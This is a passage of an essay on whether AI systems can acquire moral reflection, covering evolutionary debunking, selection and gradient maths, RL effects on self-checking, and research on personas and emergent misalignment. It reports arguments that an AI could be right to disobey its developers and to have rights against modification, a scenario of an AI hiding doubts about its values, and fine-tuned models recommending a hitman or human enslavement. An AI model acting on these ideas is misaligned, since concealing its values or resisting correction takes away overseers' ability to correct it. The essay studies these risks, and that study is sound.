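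The comparison with the eye assumes that finding moral truth takes a special faculty. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that general reason is enough. They start from Sidgwick's view that anyone who reflected carefully would see that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. It follows that we should care about everyone's good equally, a principle called universal benevolence. Selection is unlikely to have favoured this belief directly, so Street's explanation does not seem to apply to it, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer think that people reached it by reasoning.

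Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument is selective, because they use the same evolutionary considerations against egoism, the view that each person has most reason to pursue her own good. Selection would have made that view attractive whether or not it was true. Sidgwick had found both egoism and universal benevolence reasonable and ended his main book in despair over the conflict, so they use evolution to decide between the two. As Hauskeller (2015) notes in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, they defend the objectivity of only one ethical judgment. They offer no such defence of most everyday morality, including much of what people feel about family and country.

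Ruth can now tell Karl that selection would have given him his loyalty to the village even if outsiders mattered just as much, so he isn't justified in being nine-tenths sure. If his confidence falls far enough, then by his own method he should send the grain.

Karl can reply that Ruth's principle has a suspicious history too. Andes (2019) argues in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology* that evolutionary explanations can undermine rational benevolence as well. Selection gave people sympathy, perhaps along with a wish to look generous, and missionary religions spread the idea that everyone counts. People could have come to accept the principle for these reasons without seeing that it was true. Crisp (2025) returns to the argument in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, and doubts that most rational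 people would accept such extreme impartiality. If he is right, universal benevolence is unlike a theorem, which people generally accept once they have followed the proof.

### How far the comparison with mathematics goes

Mathematics is the best evidence that an ability can reach truths far beyond those that made it useful. Mathematicians in Kerala, in southern India, knew an infinite series for π by about 1500, and Leibniz found the same series in the 1670s in Paris, a very different intellectual culture. Anyone who doubts the result can check the proof line by line, as can a computer.

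Street can explain why it makes sense to trust mathematics. Someone who saw three lions go into a cave and two come out needed to get the subtraction right, so selection favoured people who did simple arithmetic correctly. Selection must also have favoured some ability to notice contradictions, because believing both that the cave is empty and that a lion is inside it is dangerous. Ruth and Karl use this ability on their moral beliefs, so the byproduct reply gives us some reason to trust their reasoning, but no reason to trust the convictions they reason from.

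A proof has starting points too, called axioms. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians learned that they could replace Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and still have a consistent geometry. They could still all agree about what followed from each set of axioms. Ruth and Karl can agree in the same way. Ruth can accept that, given Karl's principles, the village should keep the grain, and Karl can accept that, given hers, it should not. But the village still has to decide what to do with the grain, and this agreement doesn't settle that.

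Realists could point out that moral opinions have also converged. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that values have become more liberal throughout human history, and that the best explanation is that liberal values are objectively correct. If people in different societies keep moving towards the same moral conclusions, perhaps they are discovering moral truths.

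*Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) lists several other explanations, including similar economies and technology, lessons from history, the need to cooperate in a more connected world, and reasoning about consistency. Karl became more liberal through such reasoning in the second round, and nothing in the story required moral truths independent of what he and Ruth already believed. Nathan Cofnas attributes much of the trend to self-interest, although Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, finds a gap in his account. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, credits cultural evolution and argues that realism cannot explain moral progress.

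The historical trend is weak evidence about machines, since all the societies involved were human and many of them traded and argued with one another. It is also less steady than progress in mathematics. Buchanan and Powell think that concern for outsiders shrinks when people feel threatened, but hardship doesn't make people abandon established mathematical results.

Philosophers who expect moral views to converge disagree about the result. Parfit argued that the main moral theories, properly developed, converge on what he called the Triple Theory. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever does the most good overall. Parfit's account leaves out this view, according to a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

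### Would a machine converge with us?

Maria Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks AI systems could come to share human values in either of two ways, one of which requires moral realism to be true. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all accept a correct proof, and if moral truths are like mathematical ones, she sees "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about them. She doesn't call this certain, because nobody knows exactly how anyone discovers such truths. An AI that found the moral truth might still disagree with its developers, and if they had given it mistaken values, she thinks it would have a duty to disobey them.

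The other is convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately because both have to move through water. Sekatskaya suggests that any intelligent social beings will similarly need certain norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group, because groups without such a rule tend to die out. But Karl would be happy with that rule, and a society of AI systems could follow it faithfully without counting humans as members. Sekatskaya accepts that this route works only as long as cooperation benefits both sides.

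A system that can rewrite itself might also delete its concern for humans. Sekatskaya replies by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that makes people stop caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even if they were offered a reward and would not be punished for taking it, because they would judge the offer by their current values. A system that truly identified with its concern for humans would likewise refuse to delete it. This is plausible, but Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake baker would keep its goal for the same reason, so the argument does not show how a system would get good values.

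Sekatskaya thinks that systems will truly identify with human-friendly values only if people stop forcing values on them and give them rights, including protection from changes they haven't agreed to. Such rights might remove one motive for deception, but they would also prevent developers from correcting a system whose values had turned out badly. Granting them is therefore risky before anyone can tell which values a system has.

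Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, took seriously the possibility that reflection extends the values a mind starts with in a January 2026 essay. He sees much of philosophy as a way of extending concepts to cases people have not faced before. For example, someone may be sure that cruelty is wrong but not know whether this rules out medical experiments on pigs. There may be no single correct way to extend her moral views to the pigs. She may still care a great deal about extending them in her own way, even if she can't say exactly what that way is.

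Carlsmith suspects that different alien species would reach similar methods for judging whether a new technology is safe, because some predictions about safety are better than others. Ethics has no such test. Finding out which moral views people come to share doesn't tell researchers whether those views are right. So teaching an AI system to reflect on ethics as humans do may be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it physics.

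Carlsmith thinks a sufficiently advanced system will probably be capable of this kind of reflection, because it will understand very well how humans would extend their own concepts. The harder problem is disposing it to reason that way when it decides what to do. One reader objected that AI might overtake humans at nearly everything else while still being bad at philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to pause. Carlsmith allows that timing matters, since people may want good philosophical help from systems well before they are superhuman.

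He does not think the match has to be perfect. Two people can have slightly different ideas of honesty and both be honest whenever it matters, and nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI should not kill people. He is more worried about manipulation. A superintelligent adviser would influence people in ways they could not follow, and would have to judge which kinds of influence were acceptable. If its idea of manipulation differed a little from ours, we might never notice.

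Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values from human text. This makes them much more like Ruth and Karl than like the bees. But human writing contains plenty of Karl's convictions as well as Ruth's, so a model could start from either.

### When the system learns where its values came from

An AI system could also undermine its own values, as Ruth tried to undermine Karl's. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates the danger with a pill. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, selection plays the same role as the pill in shaping our moral beliefs.

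Some of these arguments apply to all moral values and others only to particular ones, such as the belief that humans matter more than other animals. If an argument against all moral values succeeds, developers won't know what values to give a system. Telling it to follow whatever moral theory is true wouldn't solve the problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgment. The more limited arguments might change whose interests the system should consider. For example, people might discover that they dismiss the interests of digital minds only because their ancestors never had to cooperate with any.

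Dale and Saad think that a capable system will eventually encounter these arguments or work them out itself, and may change its values after its developers have finished testing it. Removing the arguments from its training text would not help much, because the ideas behind them appear throughout the rest of it. Teaching the system to accept only the good arguments is also difficult. It might learn to give up a bias against animals because the bias comes from tribal instincts, and then decide for the same reason that friends and family don't matter.

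The AI would also know that humans had chosen its values, often by methods that have little to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare it to a child with a strict religious upbringing who begins to have doubts and keeps quiet about them until she leaves home. This possibility is uncomfortable for optimists, because the better a system is at reflection, the more likely it is to notice that its concern for humans came about this way.

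They recommend that developers prefer systems that change their values too little over systems that change them too much, because a bad response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a good response won't make a dangerous system safe. They also suggest giving power to a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. As a test, developers might train three copies of GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common sense. They would then give each copy made-up evidence that people think early death is bad only because of how humans evolved, and ask the copies to vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly bigger budget. If the vote had to be unanimous, one vote against would save the person.

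The idea depends on the members making different mistakes. Three copies of one model have nearly everything in common, including most of the convictions they would use to examine their other convictions. If they all started with the same mistaken conviction, they might well vote unanimously, and their agreement would be no better evidence than Karl's agreement with his brothers.

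## Does training leave room for abilities it does not reward?

If developers reward an AI system only for correct answers, it gains nothing by asking whether a task is decent. A habit of moral reflection would have to develop as a byproduct of some ability that training does reward. Biologists have an equation for how much selection for one trait can change another, and there is a rough equivalent for neural networks.

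### Lande's equation

The biologist Russell Lande published the equation, Δz = Gβ, in a 1979 paper about the evolution of brain and body size. Δz is the change in the average of each trait over one generation. β is the direct selection on each trait, meaning how much an individual's relative reproductive success rises with a little more of that trait while its other traits stay the same. G is a table of the genetic variance of each trait (how much individuals differ in it because of their genes) and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits (how far the genes that raise one also raise the other).

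For two traits, say intelligence and moral reflection, the equation becomes:

- change in intelligence = (variance of intelligence × selection on intelligence) + (link × selection on reflection)
- change in reflection = (link × selection on intelligence) + (variance of reflection × selection on reflection)

Suppose both variances are 1, the link is 0.6, and direct selection on intelligence is 0.1. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. If reflection itself doesn't affect how many children people have, intelligence rises by 0.10 per generation and reflection still rises by 0.06. The table shows what happens if reflection itself reduces that number.

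| Direct selection on reflection | Change in intelligence | Change in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| −0.03 | +0.082 | +0.03 |
| −0.06 | +0.064 | 0 |
| −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.04 |

A byproduct can therefore spread even if it does some harm. Here it stops growing when the penalty reaches 0.06 and shrinks if the penalty is larger. Because reflection and intelligence are linked, a penalty on reflection also slows the growth of intelligence.

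Singer answers the objection that selection should have eliminated concern for strangers by claiming, in effect, that the link is very close to 1. If it were exactly 1, intelligence and reflection would always change by the same amount, so selection could not reduce one without reducing the other. With a link of 0.6, selection can reduce reflection while intelligence keeps rising, as in the last row.

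The equation works fairly well on plants. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) used data from an experiment that bred *Brassica rapa*, a relative of the turnip, for height alone. Over three generations, some lines became taller and others shorter. Flower size and 12 scent compounds all had positive genetic links with height, so the equation predicted larger, more fragrant flowers in the tall lines and the opposite in the short ones. Most of the scents changed in the predicted direction, though about half of the predictions were too uncertain to rule out no change. Contrary to the prediction, flowers became larger in the short lines and hardly changed in size in the tall ones.

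In another experiment, bumblebees pollinated the plants for nine generations. Three scent compounds increased even though direct selection seems to have been against them, because selection on linked traits outweighed it. This is a biological example of the situation in the table's second row.

The links between traits can change. After three generations of breeding for height, the tall lines had lost most of their genetic variation in height, so the original table would no longer have predicted their future well. *Brassica* breeders can measure many traits at once, but *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* points out that in nature a trait often fails to change as expected, or changes in the opposite direction, because it is linked to something nobody measured. The equation also assumes an infinitely large population.

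Even the large human brain may be a byproduct. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a mathematical model that reproduces the growth of the brain over four million years. In the model, selection does not directly favour larger brains. Brain size increases because it is genetically linked to the number of ovarian follicles that mature late in development. This link arises only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and something like cumulative culture. *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, a follow-up, adds that the result holds "at least for the conditions evaluated so far". Brain size is not the same as intelligence, and a model can reproduce the fossil record but have the wrong causes. But if the model is right, a link between two traits can depend on how a species lives, which supports the pessimists'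 suspicion that links found in humans need not hold for machines.

### What a training step does to other abilities

A network's "loss" on a task is a measure of how badly it does, and training lowers it. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step on task A moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss on A. If the step is small, its effect on some other task, B, is roughly:

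change in loss on B ≈ −(step size) × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the two gradients' entries for each weight and adds up the results. Suppose a network has three weights, the gradient of A is (2, 1, 0) and the gradient of B is (1, 0, 3). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 2. With a step size of 0.01, a step on A lowers the loss on B by about 0.02, although nobody trained the network on B. If B's gradient were (0, 0, 3), the dot product would be zero and the step would not affect B. If it were (−1, 0, 3), the step would make B worse, because improving the two tasks would require moving the first weight in opposite directions.

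The dot product of the two tasks' gradients plays the same role as the genetic covariance between traits in Lande's equation, except that it can change at every training step. Training on one task improves another only when both depend on some of the same weights and, on balance, benefit from moving those weights in the same direction.

In game-playing systems, the rewarded skill shares no machinery with abilities outside the game. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing against itself, and became better than the strongest existing programs. Its developers trained a separate network for each game, and each network's skill was limited to its game. The chess network learned to represent concepts nobody had taught it, such as king safety, but those concepts help to win at chess. AlphaZero is good evidence that excellent planning can exist without moral reflection.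 It is weaker evidence about systems that can read, because its networks take in only board positions and cannot consider anything else.

Language models start with machinery that serves many tasks. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, cite research in which competitive games improved a language model's reasoning outside the games. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics also improved programming. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) reports that when the language model LongCat stopped making progress, its developers had it practise judging its own attempts, and it then learned faster and solved problems better.

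But training can weaken some abilities. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that as models trained on tasks with checkable answers, they also got better at judging whether a final answer looked right, though they could get worse at checking the reasoning step by step. Ethical questions usually have no checkable answer, so a judge can only assess the reasoning.

When one model both writes and grades answers, training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grader more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how the grader can drift until it approves nearly everything, after which the answers may get worse.

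Moral reflection involves several abilities, so training could produce some of them as byproducts without producing others. Catching mistakes in proofs probably relies on some of the same mechanisms as noticing contradictions among moral beliefs. Noticing that a colleague has gone quiet, or caring about it, has no obvious connection with proofs.

### What a small cost does

Suppose a model pauses before a mathematics problem with probability p to consider whether the task is ethical. Pausing does not affect whether it gets the answer right. A single adjustable number, w, determines p through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Reinforcement learning raises w if attempts with a pause earn more reward on average than attempts without one, and lowers it if they earn less.

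If pausing doesn't change the average reward, the expected change in p is zero when the steps are small. Luck still moves p up and down. For example, the model may pause and then happen to solve a hard problem, which makes pausing slightly more likely next time.

Now suppose pausing has a small cost, perhaps because the developers deduct points for long answers. The expected changes at each update are:

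- change in w = −(step size) × cost × p × (1 − p)
- change in p ≈ p × (1 − p) × (change in w)

Suppose the step size times the reward lost by pausing is 0.01. The first update then lowers p, the probability that the model pauses, from 0.5 by only about 0.0006. If every update has its expected effect, p falls to 0.1 after about 1,300 updates, to 0.01 after about 10,800, and to 0.001 after about 101,000. The decline slows because only attempts in which the model pauses provide evidence that pausing lowers reward, and these attempts become rarer. Doubling the lost reward would halve the number of updates needed to reach each level. A habit that slightly lowers reward may therefore survive a short training run, but a long one will nearly eliminate it.

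Developers sometimes protect such habits unintentionally by adding a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving away from the one they started with. Then p stops falling once the reward gained by lowering it further would be smaller than the extra penalty. If p starts at 0.5 and the reward lost by pausing equals the weight on the penalty, p settles at about 0.27. But this protection is easiest to remove when the reward is narrow. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers can drop the penalty when a program checks the answers, and that doing so may improve results.

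In evolution, slightly harmful traits can also survive through genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. According to a standard formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a new mutation that reduces its carriers' expected number of surviving children by one in a thousand has about a 0.4 per cent chance of spreading to everyone in a population of 100. That is close to the 0.5 per cent chance of a harmless mutation. In a population of 10,000, its chance is practically zero. Geneticists often put the long-run effective size of the human population (roughly, the number of breeding individuals) at around 10,000. Drift could therefore have preserved a tendency towards moral reflection only if it reduced the expected number of surviving children very slightly, perhaps by a few in every 100,000.

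Training is also partly random, but each update usually averages over many attempts, so training tends to remove even a small disadvantage if it is consistent, as natural selection does in a large population. Natural selection also acts on reproduction over a whole lifetime, so a farmer could spend an evening wondering about justice without leaving fewer descendants. A model that wonders about justice during a mathematics problem does so in an attempt that is being scored.

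### Self-checking in R1-Zero and later models

The best-known example of an ability that seemed to appear by itself comes from R1-Zero, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for using the required format. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers became longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" suddenly jumped. In one solution, it stopped partway through the algebra and wrote that it had reached an "aha moment".

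Much of R1-Zero's self-checking was already present in the pretrained model from which DeepSeek made it. Liu and colleagues gave that model 500 mathematics questions and found expressions of doubt and rechecking in its answers. One answer included the words "awkward silence" and then "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero did this more often, but they found that more self-checking did not necessarily mean more correct answers.

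They also found a flaw in the training method that could explain some of the growth in length. The method divides the correction for each answer by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 2,000 words therefore gets a tenth as much correction per word as a wrong answer of 200 words, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer, a byproduct that nobody wanted.

Later research suggests that models pick up the habit of writing "wait" before this kind of training. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cases in which developers had applied similar training to models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on a mathematics test rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word remained almost absent. One model went from 10.8 to 91.4 per cent and used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Similar expressions, such as "hmm" and "let me check",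 did not replace it. In the open model OLMo-3, the word became common late in pretraining, when the developers added examples of written reasoning.

Reinforcement learning sometimes strengthened a model's existing habit of checking its work. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with a deliberate arithmetic mistake. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote "wait" after 47 per cent of the flawed solutions and 20 per cent of the correct ones. Afterwards it did so for 74 and 25 per cent, so it had become better at noticing mistakes as well as more likely to object. Another training method, applied to the same starting model, did not make the word more frequent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), words such as "recheck" became more frequent when the model trained on a single problem, but slightly less frequent when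 it trained on about 1,200, as its answers got shorter.

Kou and colleagues count words, so they can miss checking that a model does without saying so. Still, their results fit the idea that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does. Liu and colleagues say this happens because a model that never produces a successful attempt gets no reward to learn from. Likewise, training can't reward a habit the model never shows.

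Training also rewarded self-checking indirectly, because catching a mistake makes a correct answer more likely. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) treats deciding whether to trust or revise an answer as a skill that the reward trains along with producing one. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), small models learned to check their work frequently only when their attempts varied enough for checking to earn some reward. Self-checking is therefore closer to an adaptation than to a byproduct, which makes it a poor precedent for moral reflection, since moral reflection does not help solve equations.

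Kou and colleagues also ran something close to that calculation in a real network. They trained a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", until it wrote the word about 7.5 times per thousand tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word did not appear once in three million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0 to 77.6 per cent. At first, nearly half of the model's answers ran out of space and earned nothing, which would heavily penalise wordy habits. But the word also vanished when the researchers allowed much longer answers. When they planted the harmless word "Next" instead, 12 per cent of it survived. A habit learned from a small amount of extra training can evidently disappear quickly once only correct answers are rewarded. The same might happen to a model taught in this way to pause over ethics.

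Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. When they put a later version through a similar round of reinforcement learning, its AIME score rose from 59 to 74 per cent. But on two tests of general helpfulness, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2.

### Philosophy and badly drawn hands

In early 2024, image generators could produce beautiful landscapes but often drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Wei Dai suggested in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* that AI might likewise become brilliant at science and technology but stay bad at philosophy. Hands were difficult because they take many poses, other objects often hide parts of them, and they make up a small part of most pictures. Similarly, good philosophy is scarce, much bad writing is also called philosophy, and both make up a tiny share of the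 training text.

Dai thought that AI-drawn hands could be fixed because anatomy is well understood, anyone can recognise a bad hand, and developers can take more photographs. With philosophy, people don't understand well what makes it good, can't easily tell whether it is improving, and can't quickly produce more good work.

One reader replied that the landscapes might have been just as bad as the hands, and that people were less sensitive to mistakes in them. Dai answered that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would draw such hands. But the reader's point should worry anyone who hopes to judge an AI's philosophy by how it looks, because most people notice a wrong number of fingers more easily than a false step in a long argument about duty.

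Image generators did get much better at drawing hands, as Dai acknowledged in a later comment. Dai also showed four leading chat models of 2025 a picture of hands with eight fingers in total. Three gave a count of ten and the fourth gave twelve. Drawing had improved after years of complaints and deliberate work, but counting had not improved with it. The comparison is loose, since a chat model that describes pictures may share little with a program that draws them, and the chat models are now old.

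Another reader expected developers to solve the problem with ordinary methods, by training on existing philosophy and asking people to rate the results. If that failed, the reader thought, people would notice and would not hand power to systems they knew to be incompetent. Dai feared that AI systems would instead become good at persuading people with bad arguments. A country can recover from a bad economic policy, but people might use AI to make their present values permanent before discovering what was wrong with those values.

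Dai explained in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) why philosophy might be hard for machines to learn. Philosophers propose ideas and arguments, evaluate them, and gradually change how they do both because of what they have already considered. Dai thought a machine might learn to evaluate arguments reasonably well. Learning to propose them is harder because there are few good examples, and the gradual change happens inside people's heads, where training data cannot record it. Today's models write out much of their reasoning, so researchers can see part of this process in a machine. But the machine would have to learn it from humans, who mostly published only their finished arguments.

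One reader of the 2019 post proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, and trusting them once they agreed with one another and with careful human thinkers. Dai objected that the models might all fail on a class of questions that nobody had yet thought to ask.

### Rewarding moral argument directly

Developers could instead try to reward good moral reasoning itself. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, at Google DeepMind, tried this with a small version of the company's Gemma 4 model. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. The model argued each case from five ethical viewpoints, such as Kant's or the utilitarians'. For each viewpoint it wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs, and was rewarded for the ones it judged best. It was a fairly good judge of human arguments.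 When people strongly preferred one of two arguments, it agreed with them 93 per cent of the time, excluding pairs on which it reached no decision.

After training, the model wrote "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons with "because". It also became more consistent: swapping the order of the two options in hard dilemmas changed its answer 6.6 per cent of the time, down from 14.3. But its judgment did not improve. When people described a personal conflict, it sided with the person telling the story about as often as before (44 per cent, against 45.3). It accepted the user's framing more often, and its score at picking the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent.

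De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use whatever premises are at hand, and the user's are the easiest to find. Ethics has no answer-checking program to catch a false premise.

The experiment also had unplanned side effects. The researchers designed training to adjust the model only for its visible answers, not for its private reasoning beforehand. The private reasoning still shrank from 392 words to 265, while the answers grew from 780 to 1,078. The model also became less consistent as a judge. The order in which it saw two human arguments affected its preference 30 per cent of the time before training and 38.5 per cent afterwards. Both changes happened because the same weights produce the reasoning, the answers and the judgments.

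The researchers ran each version of the training only once, on one small model, so larger models might do better. But Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, found a similar trade-off in a larger model. Moral rewards made it steadier under pressure but about 11 points less accurate on a test of ethical judgment.

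## What language models inherit from human writing, and what narrow training does to it

A language model can learn the moral philosophy that people had to work out for themselves, because the text it is trained to predict in pretraining includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns, quarrels between flatmates and Kant's works. To continue a debate between a Kantian and a utilitarian convincingly, the model has to represent what each would object to in the other's last remark.

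But human writing also teaches the model how fraudsters, bullies and flatterers talk, and the model must predict their words just as well. How it behaves depends on which of these patterns later training brings out, and on what happens to them during long training on narrow tasks.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues explain how one character emerges from this mixture. A developer can turn a pretrained network into a crude assistant without further training by giving it the start of a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and letting it write the assistant's next line. On their account, later training mostly refines a character the network could already write, and that character's traits explain most of the behavior users see.

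Each training example is also evidence about who the assistant is. Training the assistant to give a certain reply strengthens the kinds of character who would give it, along with their other traits. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but a child praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act, even if both say much the same things.

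Some of the evidence is odd behaviour that nobody had a reason to train. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, they wrote the beginning of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning and stopped partway through a sentence about its secret goal. The model finished the sentence with "making paperclips", a common example of a dangerous goal in stories about AI. Anthropic's training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the answer probably came from those stories.

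Researchers can also find patterns of activity inside a network that appear when it reads text by a sarcastic or sycophantic person. If they artificially strengthen such a pattern, the assistant becomes sarcastic or sycophantic too. The network seems to use the same machinery for the assistant as for the people it has read about.

One experiment fits the account less neatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message to continue in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the user would ask for a puzzle about dice, and if tails, for help poisoning a city's water supply. The model made the coin come up heads 88 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent. Over many versions of this test, the base model that Anthropic had trained it from chose each side about equally often. The assistant was not speaking in this text, so a network that only predicted text should have had no preference.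 Either the assistant character's preferences affect what the network writes even when the character isn't speaking, or the network has acquired preferences of its own.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. The possibilities range from the network being a neutral simulator, in which only the characters have goals, to its being an alien agent that plays the assistant for reasons of its own. They accept that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without a human character to draw on, as it did in programs that taught themselves chess, so using much more reinforcement learning might make the account less accurate. They did not notice this happening in 2025, when developers greatly increased the later stages of training, but this was an impression they had not tested by measurement.

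### Moral judgment in base models

If later training mainly selects a character, a base model, which has only been pretrained, should already have moral judgment. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, tested four base models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They took 2,024 claims from Norm Bank, a large collection of ordinary people's moral judgments, and asked the models whether each was true. One claim was that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. The smaller Llama model did barely better than chance. But a base model only continues text, so a bad answer may just mean that it didn't process the text as a question.

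They then used a method that needs no human answers. It labels a few claims as true or false at random, then keeps proposing and revising labels, mostly accepting changes that make the set fit together better. A set fits well if the model can predict each label from the others and no labels contradict each other. For every model, the final labels matched the human judgments at least 81 per cent of the time, more often than those from the developers' finished chat models.

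The method worked better for some subjects than for others. On ETHICS, another collection of moral judgments, Mistral 7B's score on everyday wrongs, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, rose from 67 to 96 per cent. On utilitarian questions it rose only from 49 to 60. Alizadeh and colleagues think this is because models are poor at weighing consequences. But sensible people could also disagree about some of the questions, such as whether an afternoon of hide and seek with a younger brother was more pleasant when he giggled at being caught or when it tired him out enough for a nap.

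Ruth and Karl, the villagers who disagreed about the grain, also looked for the judgments that fitted together best, but they ended up far apart because they began with different convictions. A base model begins with a large body of human opinion, so its most coherent set of judgments is close to what most people think. The scores measure only how closely the model's judgments match that majority opinion. Both collections had been public for years, so the models may also have seen some of the questions.

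In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied when dispositions appear. They used 17 copies of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, saved at different points in its pretraining. They had each copy write about a character who meant harm and then about a harmless one. Subtracting the network's average internal activity in the second case from that in the first gave them a "persona vector". Adding this vector to the network's activity makes the network write more like the malicious character, who might tell someone to keep the cash from a neighbour's lost wallet and return the wallet empty.

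The vector for malice worked after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. It may have existed earlier, because the method works only on a model that can already write coherently. Vectors from early copies of the model still worked on the finished assistant, so later training had only weakened some of these traits and had not built them from nothing. Malice and flattery weakened mostly when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed little.

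Malice is a fairly simple trait, and villains are common in online writing. Humour, which is subtler, had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not look for a trait as complex as the willingness to question one's own principles, which may also take much longer to develop.

### Insecure code

The best-known evidence of what narrow training does to this inheritance comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of 6,000 examples. Each example paired a request for programming help with code containing a security hole that the assistant did not mention. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

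The model also changed outside programming. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and it wrote elsewhere that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or hostile ones, 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

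They also tried other training data to find out what caused it.

| What GPT-4o learned to produce | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Code with security holes, without comment | Misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time |
| The same code, after a user asked for security holes, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| Help with harmful requests | More help with harmful requests, but no similar effect elsewhere |
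| Number sequences by a model with instructions to be evil | Misaligned answers, especially to questions in the format of the training examples |
| Number sequences by a model with instructions to be helpful | Few or no misaligned answers |

The second row is the most informative because the code is the same and only the reason for it differs. The persona selection model predicts this result. Someone who quietly puts security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, and a malicious person might also recommend a hitman, but someone who writes the same code for a security class is just being helpful.

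The effect doesn't depend on the training that makes a model into an assistant. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, at a higher rate, although they warn against relying on the exact figures. That model answered everything in code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. Some answers, such as a line of code that would make a web page display the words "join my cult", were hard to classify.

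Eight questions make a small test, and the rate depends on which questions researchers ask and how they mark the answers. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a 3,202-item test covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and used it across eight open models and thirteen harmful training datasets. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts stayed close to zero, so the effect is real. But models with nearly the same rate on the original questions often misbehaved in very different ways, so researchers can tell from a single percentage that something has gone wrong with a model's character, but not what.

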